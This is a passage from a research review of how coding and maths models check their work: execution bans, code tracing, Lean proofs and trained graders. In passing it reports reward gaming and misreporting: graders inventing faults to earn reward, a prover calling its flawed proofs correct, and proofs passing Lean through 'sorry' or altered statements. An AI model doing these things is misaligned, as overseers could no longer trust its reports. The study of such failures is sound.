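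The ban was also incomplete. Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug and got a usable result about 0.4 times per bug, compared with about five times when there was no limit. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified condition with test commands blocked in software. Claude Code then solved 63 bugs, compared with 67 when execution was unlimited. Under the original ban, the agents could also use a basic Python interpreter, which could run a line of ordinary Python but not load the project. The experiment therefore measures the value of running the project and its tests, and an agent with no way to run anything might do worse.

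Memorisation is harder to dismiss, because the bugs and their fixes are public and a model that remembers a fix has little need for tests. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of this concern. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% elsewhere. Such recall could explain some of the agents' success at finding the right file without running anything.

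Lin and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing the patches that each agent wrote with and without execution. An agent reciting a fix should produce the same patch twice, but only 24% of Claude Code's pairs and 1% of Codex's were identical. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model could still remember which function was at fault, or the idea behind the repair, and write the code differently each time. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of recall and tests for them before the model has seen the repository.

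The OpenCode results don't settle the matter, although they were meant to. OpenCode's model finished training before Verified was released, but Verified is drawn from a benchmark published in 2023, and the fixes were on GitHub even earlier, so the model could still have seen them in training. OpenCode also solved so few bugs that its results were unlikely to show a difference.

Memorisation may hide the benefit of running code on hard bugs, where that benefit would be largest. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded contaminated tasks from Verified, the ten leading systems' success rates fell by more than a fifth on tasks rated at one to four hours of work, and by less than a tenth on shorter ones. If models remember the answers to hard bugs, an experiment on those bugs will underestimate how much running code helps on new ones.

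### Tracing code by reasoning

Programmers sometimes check code at their desks by following it line by line with a sample input. DeskCheck, a system by Liu and colleagues (October 2026), makes an agent trace code this way in its written reasoning at set points in the task.

DeskCheck first reads the relevant files, works out which functions call which, and selects several paths through those calls. For each path, the model predicts an input that would trigger it, follows the execution step by step, and notes where the behaviour differs from what the bug report requires. In the qutebrowser case, one path ran from loading the settings to the helper that Claude Code had missed, and the model worked out that the helper would crash too.

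After writing a patch, the model traces it on inputs it chooses and corrects any faults it finds. A sub-agent with a fresh prompt then lists the requirements in the bug report and traces the patch against each one. Finally, the model works out the correct outputs for ordinary and unusual inputs, uses these inputs and outputs to write tests, and runs them with the project's existing tests.

DeskCheck therefore still runs code, but only after the first edit. It relies on tracing before that edit and uses both tracing and execution afterwards. Liu and colleagues compared it with agents that could run tests throughout, using 731 tasks from SWE-bench-Pro, a harder benchmark in four programming languages. They removed network access and the repository's history because an agent might find the real fix there. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved.

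| Model | Ordinary agent | Without DeskCheck | With DeskCheck | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | mini-SWE-agent | 54.72 | 65.25 | 10.53 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | mini-SWE-agent | 53.08 | 59.37 | 6.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 42.82 | 51.16 | 8.34 |

These gains are too large and consistent to be chance. With MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck solved 97 tasks that mini-SWE-agent did not, while mini-SWE-agent, judging by the totals, solved about 20 that DeskCheck did not. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gains, because DeskCheck used 6% more tokens with MiniMax-M3, 15% more with Haiku and 14% fewer with GPT-5.6-Luna. However, it cost about a quarter more per task.

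Liu and colleagues also gave the ordinary agents two more tries at the 220 tasks that only DeskCheck had solved, and the agents solved 37. That suggests most of DeskCheck's wins were more than luck. But Liu and colleagues report no matching rerun of DeskCheck, which might also have failed some of those tasks on another try.

To find out which stages mattered, they removed the tracing and restored it one stage at a time, using MiniMax-M3 on 100 of the tasks. Everything else, including the final tests, stayed in place.

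| Stages with tracing | Resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Locating the fault | 56 |
| Locating and repairing | 58 |
| Locating, repairing and auditing requirements | 61 |
| All of these, and planning the final tests | 68 |

The version with no tracing scored the same as mini-SWE-agent, so dividing the work among sub-agents did not produce the gain. The total gain of 15 tasks is good evidence that tracing as a whole helps. The smaller gains of two or three tasks from individual stages could each be noise, and because the stages were added back in a fixed order, the effect of each alone is unknown.

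The largest improvement came when the agent reasoned about inputs and outputs before writing and running tests. In one task, a function had to recognise audiobooks, DVDs and other items that aren't books. Mini-SWE-agent tested "DVD" and "Audiobook" but not "dvd", so its faulty patch passed. DeskCheck reasoned about the inputs and outputs first and included "dvd" in its tests. That test failed, and the agent fixed the patch.

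Tracing can also cover cases that are awkward to test. One task, from the automation tool Ansible, required a function to raise an error when a parent process called it. Mini-SWE-agent spent 14 steps trying to set up the processes for a test, then stopped and submitted an almost correct patch. DeskCheck started with the same patch, traced a call from the parent process, and found that the function would not raise the error.

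### What the correlations add

Some of the other evidence for DeskCheck is only correlational. Before building it, Liu and colleagues searched 7,955 existing records for passages where an agent reasoned about how code would behave when run. Agents resolved 69.84% of tasks when they reasoned this way and 50.81% when they did not.

The 19-point difference can't be read as the effect of tracing, because the records came from 14 combinations of agent and model, and better combinations may both reason more and solve more. OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning, so some tracing will have gone uncounted. Task difficulty is a less likely explanation, since agents traced code slightly more often on harder tasks, which should have lowered the success rate when they traced.

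The results for individual stages have a similar weakness. Among tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed with MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck solved 57% of those in which tracing led it to revise its first patch, and 27% of the others. But the model revised a patch only when it found a fault, and the tasks where it found one may be easier to solve. The ablation avoids this problem by comparing results on the same tasks with and without tracing.

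DeskCheck's early advantage in locating faults also nearly disappeared by the time the systems submitted their patches. When DeskCheck used MiniMax-M3 on 107 Python bugs, its first list of functions to edit contained 69% of those that the real fix changed. SWE-Doctor, which diagnoses bugs by running many reproduction tests, listed only 18%. By submission, the figures were 65% and 63%. DeskCheck still solved 74% of the bugs against SWE-Doctor's 61%, so most of its lead probably arose after the systems had found the fault.

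### Predicting test results

DeskCheck relies on a model's existing ability to trace code. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues trained models to trace code better in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. Their April 2026 experiments used single-file competition problems, which are much simpler to trace than a repository.

Researchers trained a model on plain-language descriptions of how real programs had run, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correctly predicting a program's output. At test time, the model wrote a program, predicted its output on the example tests in the problem, and compared the prediction with the expected answer. It then submitted the program or rewrote it and repeated the process, writing up to ten versions.

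On 282 competition problems, a version of Meta's CWM model trained only to solve problems scored 60.8%. The model that predicted its own test results scored 63.2%, or 65.3% when it received real results. On a second set of 287 problems, the scores were 61.0%, 62.3% and 63.8%. Predicting test results thus gave about half the gain of running the tests.

The predictions were accurate enough that revision fixed more programs than it broke. On the first set, 57.8% of the model's initial programs were right. Revision fixed about a quarter of the wrong programs and broke about 9% of the right ones. However, the initial score was 3 points lower than that of the model trained only to solve problems, so part of the improvement made up for that gap.

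The same procedure lowered scores for models without the special training. Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 points on the first set and 20.1 on the second, and the original CWM lost 4.8 and 7.4. Maimon and colleagues found that these models often predicted outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback. Even the trained models had trouble with calculations such as multiplying large numbers.

The trained model did even better when it wrote ten separate programs and submitted the one it predicted would pass the most example tests. Maimon and colleagues suspect that repeated fixing kept the model too close to its first approach. Verma found a similar effect in small models that were shown their failed code.

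Nobody has yet shown that predicted results work as well in repositories. *SWE-World* (2026) attempts this by training a model to replace the software environment where an agent would normally run its code.

### Restricting the tools and stopping the tests

In a July 2026 experiment, Yang, Yu and Desell removed all of an agent's tools except one for running Python and shell code (*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*). Agents in the other two conditions could also run code, so the experiment tested the form of the tools and, unlike the ban on execution, didn't measure the value of execution.

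On 100 SWE-bench bugs, the restriction changed the success rate by less than 2 percentage points for both Claude Code and Codex. It cut Codex's costs by 20%, because one script could do the work of several tool calls. Claude Code produced 40% more output because it had to write a script for every edit. Its costs rose by 14%, though that rise could be due to chance.

The experiment does show how much results vary from run to run. Each agent attempted every bug nine times, three times with each set of tools. Claude Code got the same result all nine times on only 74% of the bugs, and Codex on 79%. Lin and colleagues ran each condition once, so many of the bugs that seemed to need execution, or to be harder to fix with it, might have turned out differently on a second attempt.

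In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (November 2026) studied what agents gain by continuing to work after their tests pass. They recorded about 6,000 runs by eight open models on Verified. They then replayed the commands and scored the intermediate patches with the hidden tests to see when a patch became correct and whether later work broke it.

In mini-SWE-agent, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, typically ran 18 more commands after its first passing test. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, yet in 80–87% of the runs the model submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate system, 66% of the cost came after the first passing test.

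Stopping at once is still risky, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent had seen a test pass. Yang, Xue and colleagues calculate the effect of a stopping rule as

change in success rate = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, and u is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch. The last term, δ, is the share of those changes that would have repaired a wrong patch minus the share that would have broken a correct one.

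They tested a rule that stops the agent once the same patch has passed twice. In SWE-agent, Qwen would have gone on to change its patch after 40% of the stops. Repairs would have outnumbered breakages by 8% of those changes, so the rule lowered its success rate by 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen would have changed its patch after only 10% of the stops, with a similar benefit per change, and the rule lowered its success rate by 0.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping it early raised its success rate by 0.9 points.

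In a planned replication on 386 new runs with Qwen in mini-SWE-agent, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point. As with Lin and colleagues' ban, the replication showed a clear saving but did not establish equal quality, because the data could not rule out a loss of more than 2 percentage points. The models also ran locally, with extended reasoning mostly turned off, so frontier agents may behave differently.

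Agents seem to keep working after their patch is already correct. When asked at its first passing test whether to submit, Qwen agreed only 6–7% of the time, although its patch was already correct in 61–72% of the cases where it continued.

### When running code still pays

If a project's tests already run, it makes sense to use them once the agent has a patch. On Verified, all three agents solved slightly more bugs with execution, and DeskCheck's largest gain came from planning better final tests. Skipping execution makes more sense when setting up the environment would be slow or expensive and losing a few points is acceptable. The evidence is weakest for running tests repeatedly before the first edit.

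Running the code should matter more when the code alone does not determine what happens. In a distributed system, for example, programs on several machines exchange messages, and a bug may appear only if a timeout fires before a reply arrives. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 such bugs and tested ten models on the 31 hardest, with and without a short file of debugging information, which could include logs, error traces and notes on suspicious code. The file raised the average success rate from 31.0% to 50.0%.

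That 19-point gain can't be credited to running code alone, because the files also included notes from reading the code, and the agents could run commands in both conditions. Still, the result shows that the right evidence can help a great deal when an agent would struggle to collect it on its own. GLM 4.7 went from 9.7% to 48.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.9 points while using 61% fewer tokens.

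Accurate output can still mislead a model. Yan and colleagues found that when the symptom appeared far from the fault, a genuine test failure sometimes led a strong model to focus on the wrong layer of the system. Lin and colleagues expect execution to help with slow code and security flaws too, but they did not test either.

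## Mathematics with a proof checker, a trained grader or neither

Proof checkers are stricter verifiers than software tests, because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. A proof checker examines every step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step fails. But most mathematicians write in ordinary language, where no program can decide whether an argument is right, so a person or another model has to judge it.

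### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the experiments on formal proof use Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The author states a theorem and then writes a series of commands called tactics. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements the author still has to prove, along with the facts available for each. A tactic can settle a goal or replace it with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. If a tactic fails, Lean reports the line, the kind of error and often the goal at that point.

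Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, describe a model that had to prove that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number n. The model tried to show by induction on the exponent that 4ⁿ⁺¹ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. Induction starts at zero, and 4⁰ is 1, so the first case was false, and Lean reported an unsolved goal of "False". Lean also reported an unsolved goal near the end of the proof. That goal was true and followed from facts already in the proof, but the tactic had failed to use them.

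The same message thus appeared for a mathematical mistake and for a gap in the automation, and the model had to tell the two apart. It only partly succeeded, remarking that proving "False" made no sense there without explaining why the goal had appeared. But it then switched to induction on n, which starts from 4¹ + 20 = 24, and Lean accepted the new proof.

When Li and colleagues ran Kimina-Prover, a model with 8 billion parameters, on school-level competition problems, three messages from the proof checker accounted for just over half of the errors. Some messages are much easier to act on than others. On problems that their base model had not solved in 64 attempts, revision fixed about 1.4% of references to unknown names, but under 0.1% of failures by a tactic that proves inequalities. Arimbur found that models repairing short programs also fixed name errors more often than wrong results.

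### What Lean cannot check

A Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so *Ax-Prover* (2025) accepts a proof only if the file has no errors and no "sorry". *MechGeo* (2026) also requires that the model leave the theorem's statement unchanged and use only permitted axioms, because it could otherwise prove an easier theorem or assume what it needed.

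Lean, like the program checker Verus, cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation of a problem about differences may therefore be false or trivial. If a translator writes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept its proof.

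Such mistakes are common in automatic translations. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that people checked a sample of unsolved problems from one large training set and found faulty formal statements in over 80% of them. The rate for the whole set is lower, because false statements are likely to stay unsolved. The same researchers trained a better translator, but it still failed on 72 of 300 competition problems, compared with 139 for an earlier one. People don't have to check every line of a formal proof, but someone still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

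### Proving with and without compiler feedback

Lin, Tang and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to write complete Lean proofs and revise them using Lean's error messages. They gave each model 32 attempts per problem, either without revision or with up to two revisions of each failed proof. On MiniF2F, a set of 244 school-level competition problems, revision raised the share solved from 88.1% to 90.4% for the larger model and from 84.6% to 86.7% for the smaller one. On PutnamBench, which has 644 problems from an undergraduate competition, the larger model solved 43 problems without revision and 57 with it.

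However, 32 attempts with two revisions each can produce 96 proofs. With 128 fresh proofs and no feedback, the larger model reached 90.5% on MiniF2F and the smaller one 86.5%, so feedback had little or no advantage per proof. Feedback looks slightly better per token, because the token limit for a proof and both its revisions was only a third higher than for a single fresh proof, and the larger model reached only 89.8% with 64 fresh proofs.

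A longer loop gave a clearer gain. The model solved 92.7% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts when it had up to five revisions and a longer context. Without revisions, it solved 91.0% with 256 attempts and 92.2% with 8,192. Accuracy fell when Lin, Tang and colleagues removed the error messages but kept the rest of the loop, which is good evidence that the model used the messages' content.

Li and colleagues built their system on the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model and counted every proof, fresh or revised, as one attempt. At each step, the system randomly picks either the original problem, to write a fresh proof, or one of the failed proofs so far, to revise it. The model sees only the proof it is revising, with each error message inserted at the relevant line. They also tested it on ProofNet, which contains undergraduate textbook problems, and MathOlympiadBench, which contains olympiad problems.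 The first three columns of results give the percentage of problems solved in 64 attempts, and the last two give the number of PutnamBench problems solved, out of 660.

| Model and method | MiniF2F | ProofNet | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench, 64 attempts | PutnamBench, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, fresh proofs only | 84.4 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 32 | 41 |
| Original model, with revisions | 84.0 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 46 | – |
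| Trained further on solved problems, fresh proofs only | 84.8 | 19.1 | 12.5 | 28 | 44 |
| Trained to revise, with revisions | 84.4 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 63 | 104 |
| Trained to revise, with a model choosing what to revise | 86.9 | 24.3 | 34.4 | 63 | 110 |

The first two rows compare the same model with the same number of attempts. Revision made no difference on MiniF2F but helped a lot on the three harder sets. This is much stronger evidence for feedback than the small-model results on short programs, where resampling without feedback did as well or better.

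The baseline in Li and colleagues' experiment may be too low. The original model solved 41 PutnamBench problems with 256 fresh proofs per problem, while Lin, Tang and colleagues report that it solved 43 with 32 attempts per problem. Lin, Tang and colleagues used Lean 4.9, Li and colleagues used Lean 4.15, and names in Lean's library change between versions. If outdated names caused some of the failures, part of the gain came from error messages that revealed the name changes.

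Li and colleagues also work out when revision should win. Let p be the chance that a fresh proof succeeds and q the chance that a revision does, and suppose both stay constant. When the system makes its k-th choice, it picks the original problem with probability 1/k, so n attempts include on average Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n fresh proofs. The chance of solving the problem is then roughly

1 − (1 − p)^Hₙ × (1 − q)^(n − Hₙ)

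Of 64 attempts, only about five are fresh proofs, and the rest are revisions. If each fresh proof has a 1% chance of success and each revision has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 84%, compared with 47% for 64 fresh proofs. Revision does worse if a revision is less likely to succeed than a fresh proof. It can therefore help most on problems that a model almost never solves from scratch but can get close to.

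The position of the error messages also matters. On 477 MiniF2F problems, an earlier 7-billion-parameter Kimina model solved 277 when given two fresh attempts at each. After training on revisions, it solved 284 with one attempt and one revision, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers trained it the same way but put the messages at the end of the file, it solved 246.

Other work gives less direct support. *OProver* (2026) attributes most of its gains to compiler feedback, but the version it tested without feedback stopped after the first round, so it made fewer attempts. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) tested a system on theorems from seven Lean projects. After the system's first attempts failed, revising them proved 61 more theorems and starting again proved 3. Those totals depend partly on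 how often the system chose each option.

Better training can also make up for not revising failed proofs. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) writes each proof from scratch and solved 59 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts per problem, close to the 63 that Li and colleagues reached with revisions. With 2,048 attempts it solved 93, still fewer than the 110 that Li and colleagues solved with 256. All these models are far behind Aleph, a proprietary system that Li and colleagues list as having solved 668 problems, nearly the whole set.

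### Checking a constructed object

Some problems ask for a mathematical object, and an ordinary program can check the answer, much as a sound verifier checks a plan. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects 121 such problems from competitions. One asks for a 10-by-10 matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank (the number of independent rows) of at most 3. When an answer is wrong, the verifier can report which condition failed and give details such as the matrix's actual rank.

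OpenAI's o3-mini scored 60.54% when it received feedback only on the format of its answers, and 66.94% when it also received detailed feedback from the true verifiers. Some of the 6.4-point gain may have come from extra tries, because with format feedback alone the model could not retry after a well-formatted wrong answer. A better model made a larger difference, with GPT-5 reaching 82.0% later in 2025.

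Balunović and colleagues treat 66.94% as an upper limit for a model that writes its own verifiers. The models they tried could not write correct ones. People make mistakes in verifiers too. The researchers later dropped five problems and corrected the verifiers for five more. The matrix verifier printed in the paper would reject every right answer, because it requires the diagonal entries to be zero and then rejects any entry that isn't positive.

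### Training a grader for written proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The grader had to list each proof's faults and predict its score. During reinforcement learning, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

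A grader can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and used its rating in the first grader's reward. The average quality of the fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second grader also supplied those quality ratings, so the first may partly have learned to write reports that the second rated highly.

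The next step was to train a model that writes proofs to judge them as well. When Shao and colleagues asked for a proof and an assessment in one response, the model tended to call its proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They changed the reward, for responses in the right format, to

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the model's own score × quality of its assessment

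Suppose the grader gives a proof 0.5. If the model rates its own proof as perfect, its reward is at most 0.50. If it rates the proof 0.5 and describes the faults accurately, its reward is 0.62. The reward reaches 1 only if the proof is correct and the model rates it as correct, so fixing a fault raises the reward more than admitting it does.

The trained model could then revise its own work without an outside grader. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its proofs improved substantially as the limit on attempts rose from one to eight. The proofs it rated highest were better than its average proof. The same training process produced the grader that measured this improvement, so the result needs independent confirmation.

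Mathematicians marked the model's best proofs in three competitions. It fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 IMO and 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had all passed 64 of the model's own checks, and for the other problems the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. Because the same model made all 64 checks, it could miss the same mistake in every one.

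### Training a model only to judge

If judging and solving draw on the same abilities, training one might improve the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded one version of each model for solving problems, and the other only for judging whether its own answers were right. The judging version trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

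The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems and the average number of tokens per answer. The last three columns show how accurately each model judged another model's answers.

| Model size | Solving accuracy, trained to solve | Solving accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge | Judging accuracy, before training | Judging accuracy, trained to solve | Judging accuracy, trained to judge |
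|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

On average, models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and used fewer tokens. But they did worse on some tests. On the 2025 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after training to judge and 18.1% after training to solve.

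Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems does not teach it to judge answers. This holds for the two smaller models, but training the 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems improved its judgement of another model's answers almost as much as training it to judge did.

### Exact calculation without an answer key

A model can also use software for the calculations in a check. In Zou, Zhu and colleagues' *AMTFV* (2026), the model decides how to check an answer and sends the calculation to a mathematics program. Suppose a chocolate bar costs c, a vanilla bar costs c + 2, and the problem asks for the total cost of six chocolate bars and three vanilla bars. If the proposed answer is 8c + 6, the program subtracts it from 6c + 3(c + 2) and gets c. Since the difference is not zero, the model rejects the answer. If the model later keeps an answer that failed its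 check, it revises the check.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 170 competition problems with seven model settings, for 1,190 cases in total. They compared it with ProgCo, which checks answers with programs that the model writes, and with a version of ProgCo that runs those programs in Python. The table gives the repair and damage rates in percent.

| Method | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
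| ProgCo | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| ProgCo with Python | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| AMTFV | 18.4 | 2.8 |

AMTFV corrected more wrong answers and made fewer right answers wrong. Given its pooled rates and the break-even rule for revision, it should raise accuracy for models that start below about 87%, compared with about 74% for ProgCo with Python. AMTFV raised the score of DeepSeek-Flash with extended thinking from 88.8% to 89.4%, a gain of one problem, while plain reflection lowered it to 84.1%.

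AMTFV is not a sound verifier because the model chooses what the software calculates. The calculations are exact, but the model can check the wrong quantity or leave out a condition, much as it can write a test with the wrong expected output.

The tools also account for only part of the largest gains. AMTFV raised DeepSeek-Pro's score from 38.8% to 57.1%, but Self-Refine, which uses only the model's written feedback, raised it to 53.5%. Extended thinking helped DeepSeek-Flash far more than AMTFV did. With extended thinking off, AMTFV raised the score from 44.1% to 61.2%, while turning it on gave 88.8% before any revision.

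### Whether training replaces the verifier

Training can let a model work without an outside verifier during use, but its proofs still need checking. DeepSeekMath-V2 grades its own proofs, and it did a great deal of grading to get its competition results. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times, and could then write 512 revised proofs in each of up to 16 rounds, for a total of more than 8,000 proofs.

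In formal mathematics, training a model to revise proofs made compiler feedback more useful. After this training, Li and colleagues' model solved 63 PutnamBench problems using the feedback with a budget of 64 attempts, up from 46. Further training on solved problems, without revision, did not help at the same budget.

Advice from a trained grader has had smaller effects. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two answers and explain their faults. On two years of AIME problems, its explanations changed three models' scores by between −1 and +6 points, and the largest gain is only about two problems. The grader was more useful for deciding when to stop. On the 2025 AIME, it let a larger model reach 77% with a quarter fewer tokens than a majority vote used.

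*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trains models to predict which messages the proof checker Lean would give and where in the proof they would appear. These predictions could help discard weak candidates with little computation, but they cannot certify a proof. *Ax-Prover* runs a separate final check even though its prover can already see Lean's error messages, because the prover sometimes stops while errors remain.

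## Telling genuine corrections from superficial edits

Lean can verify whether a revised proof works, but most code has no check that strict. To revise a program, a model has to make the right change and recognise whether it solved the problem, which are separate abilities. A model may fix a bug and then undo the fix because it cannot tell that the program is now correct, or it may detect that a patch is wrong but be unable to write a better one.

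Take a function that should keep a number between two limits:

```python
def clamp(x, low, high):
    if x < low:
        return high
    if x > high:
        return low
    return x
```

It returns the wrong limit in both cases, so `clamp(15, 0, 10)` gives 0 instead of 10. A model asked to fix it might make any of these edits:

- Swap the two returned limits. This is a genuine correction.
- Rename `x` to `value`. This is a superficial edit.
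- Correct only the first return. Now `clamp(-3, 0, 10)` gives 0, as it should, but `clamp(15, 0, 10)` still gives 0 as well.
- Replace `return x` with `return min(x, high - 1)`, in the mistaken belief that the range excludes its upper limit. Before the edit, `clamp(10, 0, 10)` correctly gave 10, and now it gives 9.

The partial fix and the genuine one both pass a test that checks only `clamp(-3, 0, 10)`. All four edits pass a test of `clamp(5, 0, 10)`, as does the original buggy code.

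### Fixing programs without a test or a specification

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, September 2026) measured what models do to programs without external feedback. The study used 20 randomly chosen competitive programming problems, with 40 C++ submissions for each, including both correct and incorrect ones. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, had to fix any bugs they found, and each new version became the next input, for up to 100 rounds. The prompt contained only the current program, with no test output, record of earlier rounds or problem description.

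The models used two edit formats. In one, they wrote out the whole corrected file. In the other, they named the most important bug and gave a short passage to find and its replacement. The table shows the repair and damage rates per round, in percent, when the models ran without randomness.

| Model | Edit format | Starting program | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Search and replace | Correct | 6.2 | 29.3 |
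| Gemini | Search and replace | Incorrect | 2.3 | 26.1 |
| Gemini | Whole file | Correct | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Gemini | Whole file | Incorrect | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen | Search and replace | Correct | 4.1 | 42.4 |
| Qwen | Search and replace | Incorrect | 0.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen | Whole file | Correct | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen | Whole file | Incorrect | 1.9 | 6.3 |

The rates cover every round of a run, so runs that began with an incorrect program also have a damage rate. In those runs the model repaired the program and later broke it again.

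The repair rate exceeded the damage rate only when Gemini rewrote whole files that had started out incorrect. The 2.8-point gap is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. Even if the gap is real, the break-even rule for revision implies that another round would raise accuracy only while fewer than about 58% of the programs were correct. For Gemini's search-and-replace edits to programs that started out correct, the break-even point is about 17%.

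With some randomness in the output, damage exceeded repair in all eight settings. The whole-file rates were much lower, under 2% per round, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because runs without randomness stopped as soon as a version repeated, while the others could continue for 100 rounds, many of which hardly changed the program.

These rates are limited as evidence because the models didn't see the problem description. Nobody could tell from the code of `clamp` alone whether the range should exclude its upper limit, and competition programs often depend on such details. An agent with a bug report would probably do better. Still, the models regularly reported bugs in correct programs, even though the prompt let them answer that there were none.

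### Adding and removing the same change

Many runs ended in a cycle. In one published example, Gemini changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Each time, its explanation criticised the version it was about to write instead of the one it was replacing.

Because the setup has no randomness and keeps no record of earlier rounds, the loop repeats forever once an old version of the program returns. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so their final result depended only on when the loop stopped.

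Search-and-replace edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file lets a model keep the logic consistent, whereas a local change may require another change elsewhere. They also suspect that a model has one preferred way to write a given program and treats correct alternatives as faulty.

They then tested whether they could control how readily Qwen made edits. They computed the average difference between its internal activity on programs it confidently judged buggy and on programs it confidently judged clean. When they subtracted part of this difference while the model worked, it stopped editing altogether, so it neither broke correct programs nor fixed incorrect ones. The adjustment changed how readily the model treated code as buggy, but did not make it better at telling good code from bad.

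### Rewriting instead of repairing

Even when a model does fix a bug, it may change far more than it needs to. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared fixes by OpenAI models with the fixes that programmers had made to their own code. They collected about 3,000 submissions from seven Codeforces users and kept 567 pairs of a failed submission and its later correction. To exclude cases where the programmer had started again, they kept only pairs that were at least 60% similar, using

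similarity = c / (c + d + a)

The similarity between two programs is the number of lines they share divided by the total number of shared, deleted and added lines. If a programmer fixes a bug by changing one line of a 40-line program, that counts as one deletion and one addition, so the similarity is 39/41, or 95%. If a model changes five lines to fix the same bug, the similarity is 35/45, or 78%, and its score relative to the programmer's is 0.82.

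One prompt instructed the model to make the smallest possible fix and included a warning that each changed line would lose points. A second prompt, automatically optimised from the first, emphasised small edits even more. A third left out the failed program and instructed the model to write a new solution. The table averages the results over the 356 test pairs.

| Model | Solved, minimal fix (%) | Solved, optimised prompt (%) | Solved, from scratch (%) | Relative similarity, minimal fix | Relative similarity, optimised prompt | Relative similarity, from scratch |
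|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 76 | 76 | 90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83 | 77 | 90 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89 | 84 | 96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

All three models solved more problems from scratch than by repairing a nearly correct program. But when the programmer's own fix had been tiny, GPT-5.1 did about equally well both ways, solving 95% by repair and 93% from scratch.

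Stoica and colleagues conclude that models tend to rewrite code when asked to fix it. The averages support a milder claim, that the models usually kept much of the original and changed some extra lines. The requested fixes had a relative similarity far above that of fresh solutions, which was about 0.1. Small models on short Python tasks had the opposite problem and often returned a near-copy of the failed program.

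The advantage of starting from scratch may also come partly from memory, because remembered solutions help most when the model is free to write them out. The problems are public, and some date from 2015, so the model may have seen solutions in training.

A small, well-placed edit can still be wrong. With the optimised prompt, which asked for smaller edits, GPT-5.1's edits were almost as small as the programmers', but it solved 84% of the problems instead of 89%.

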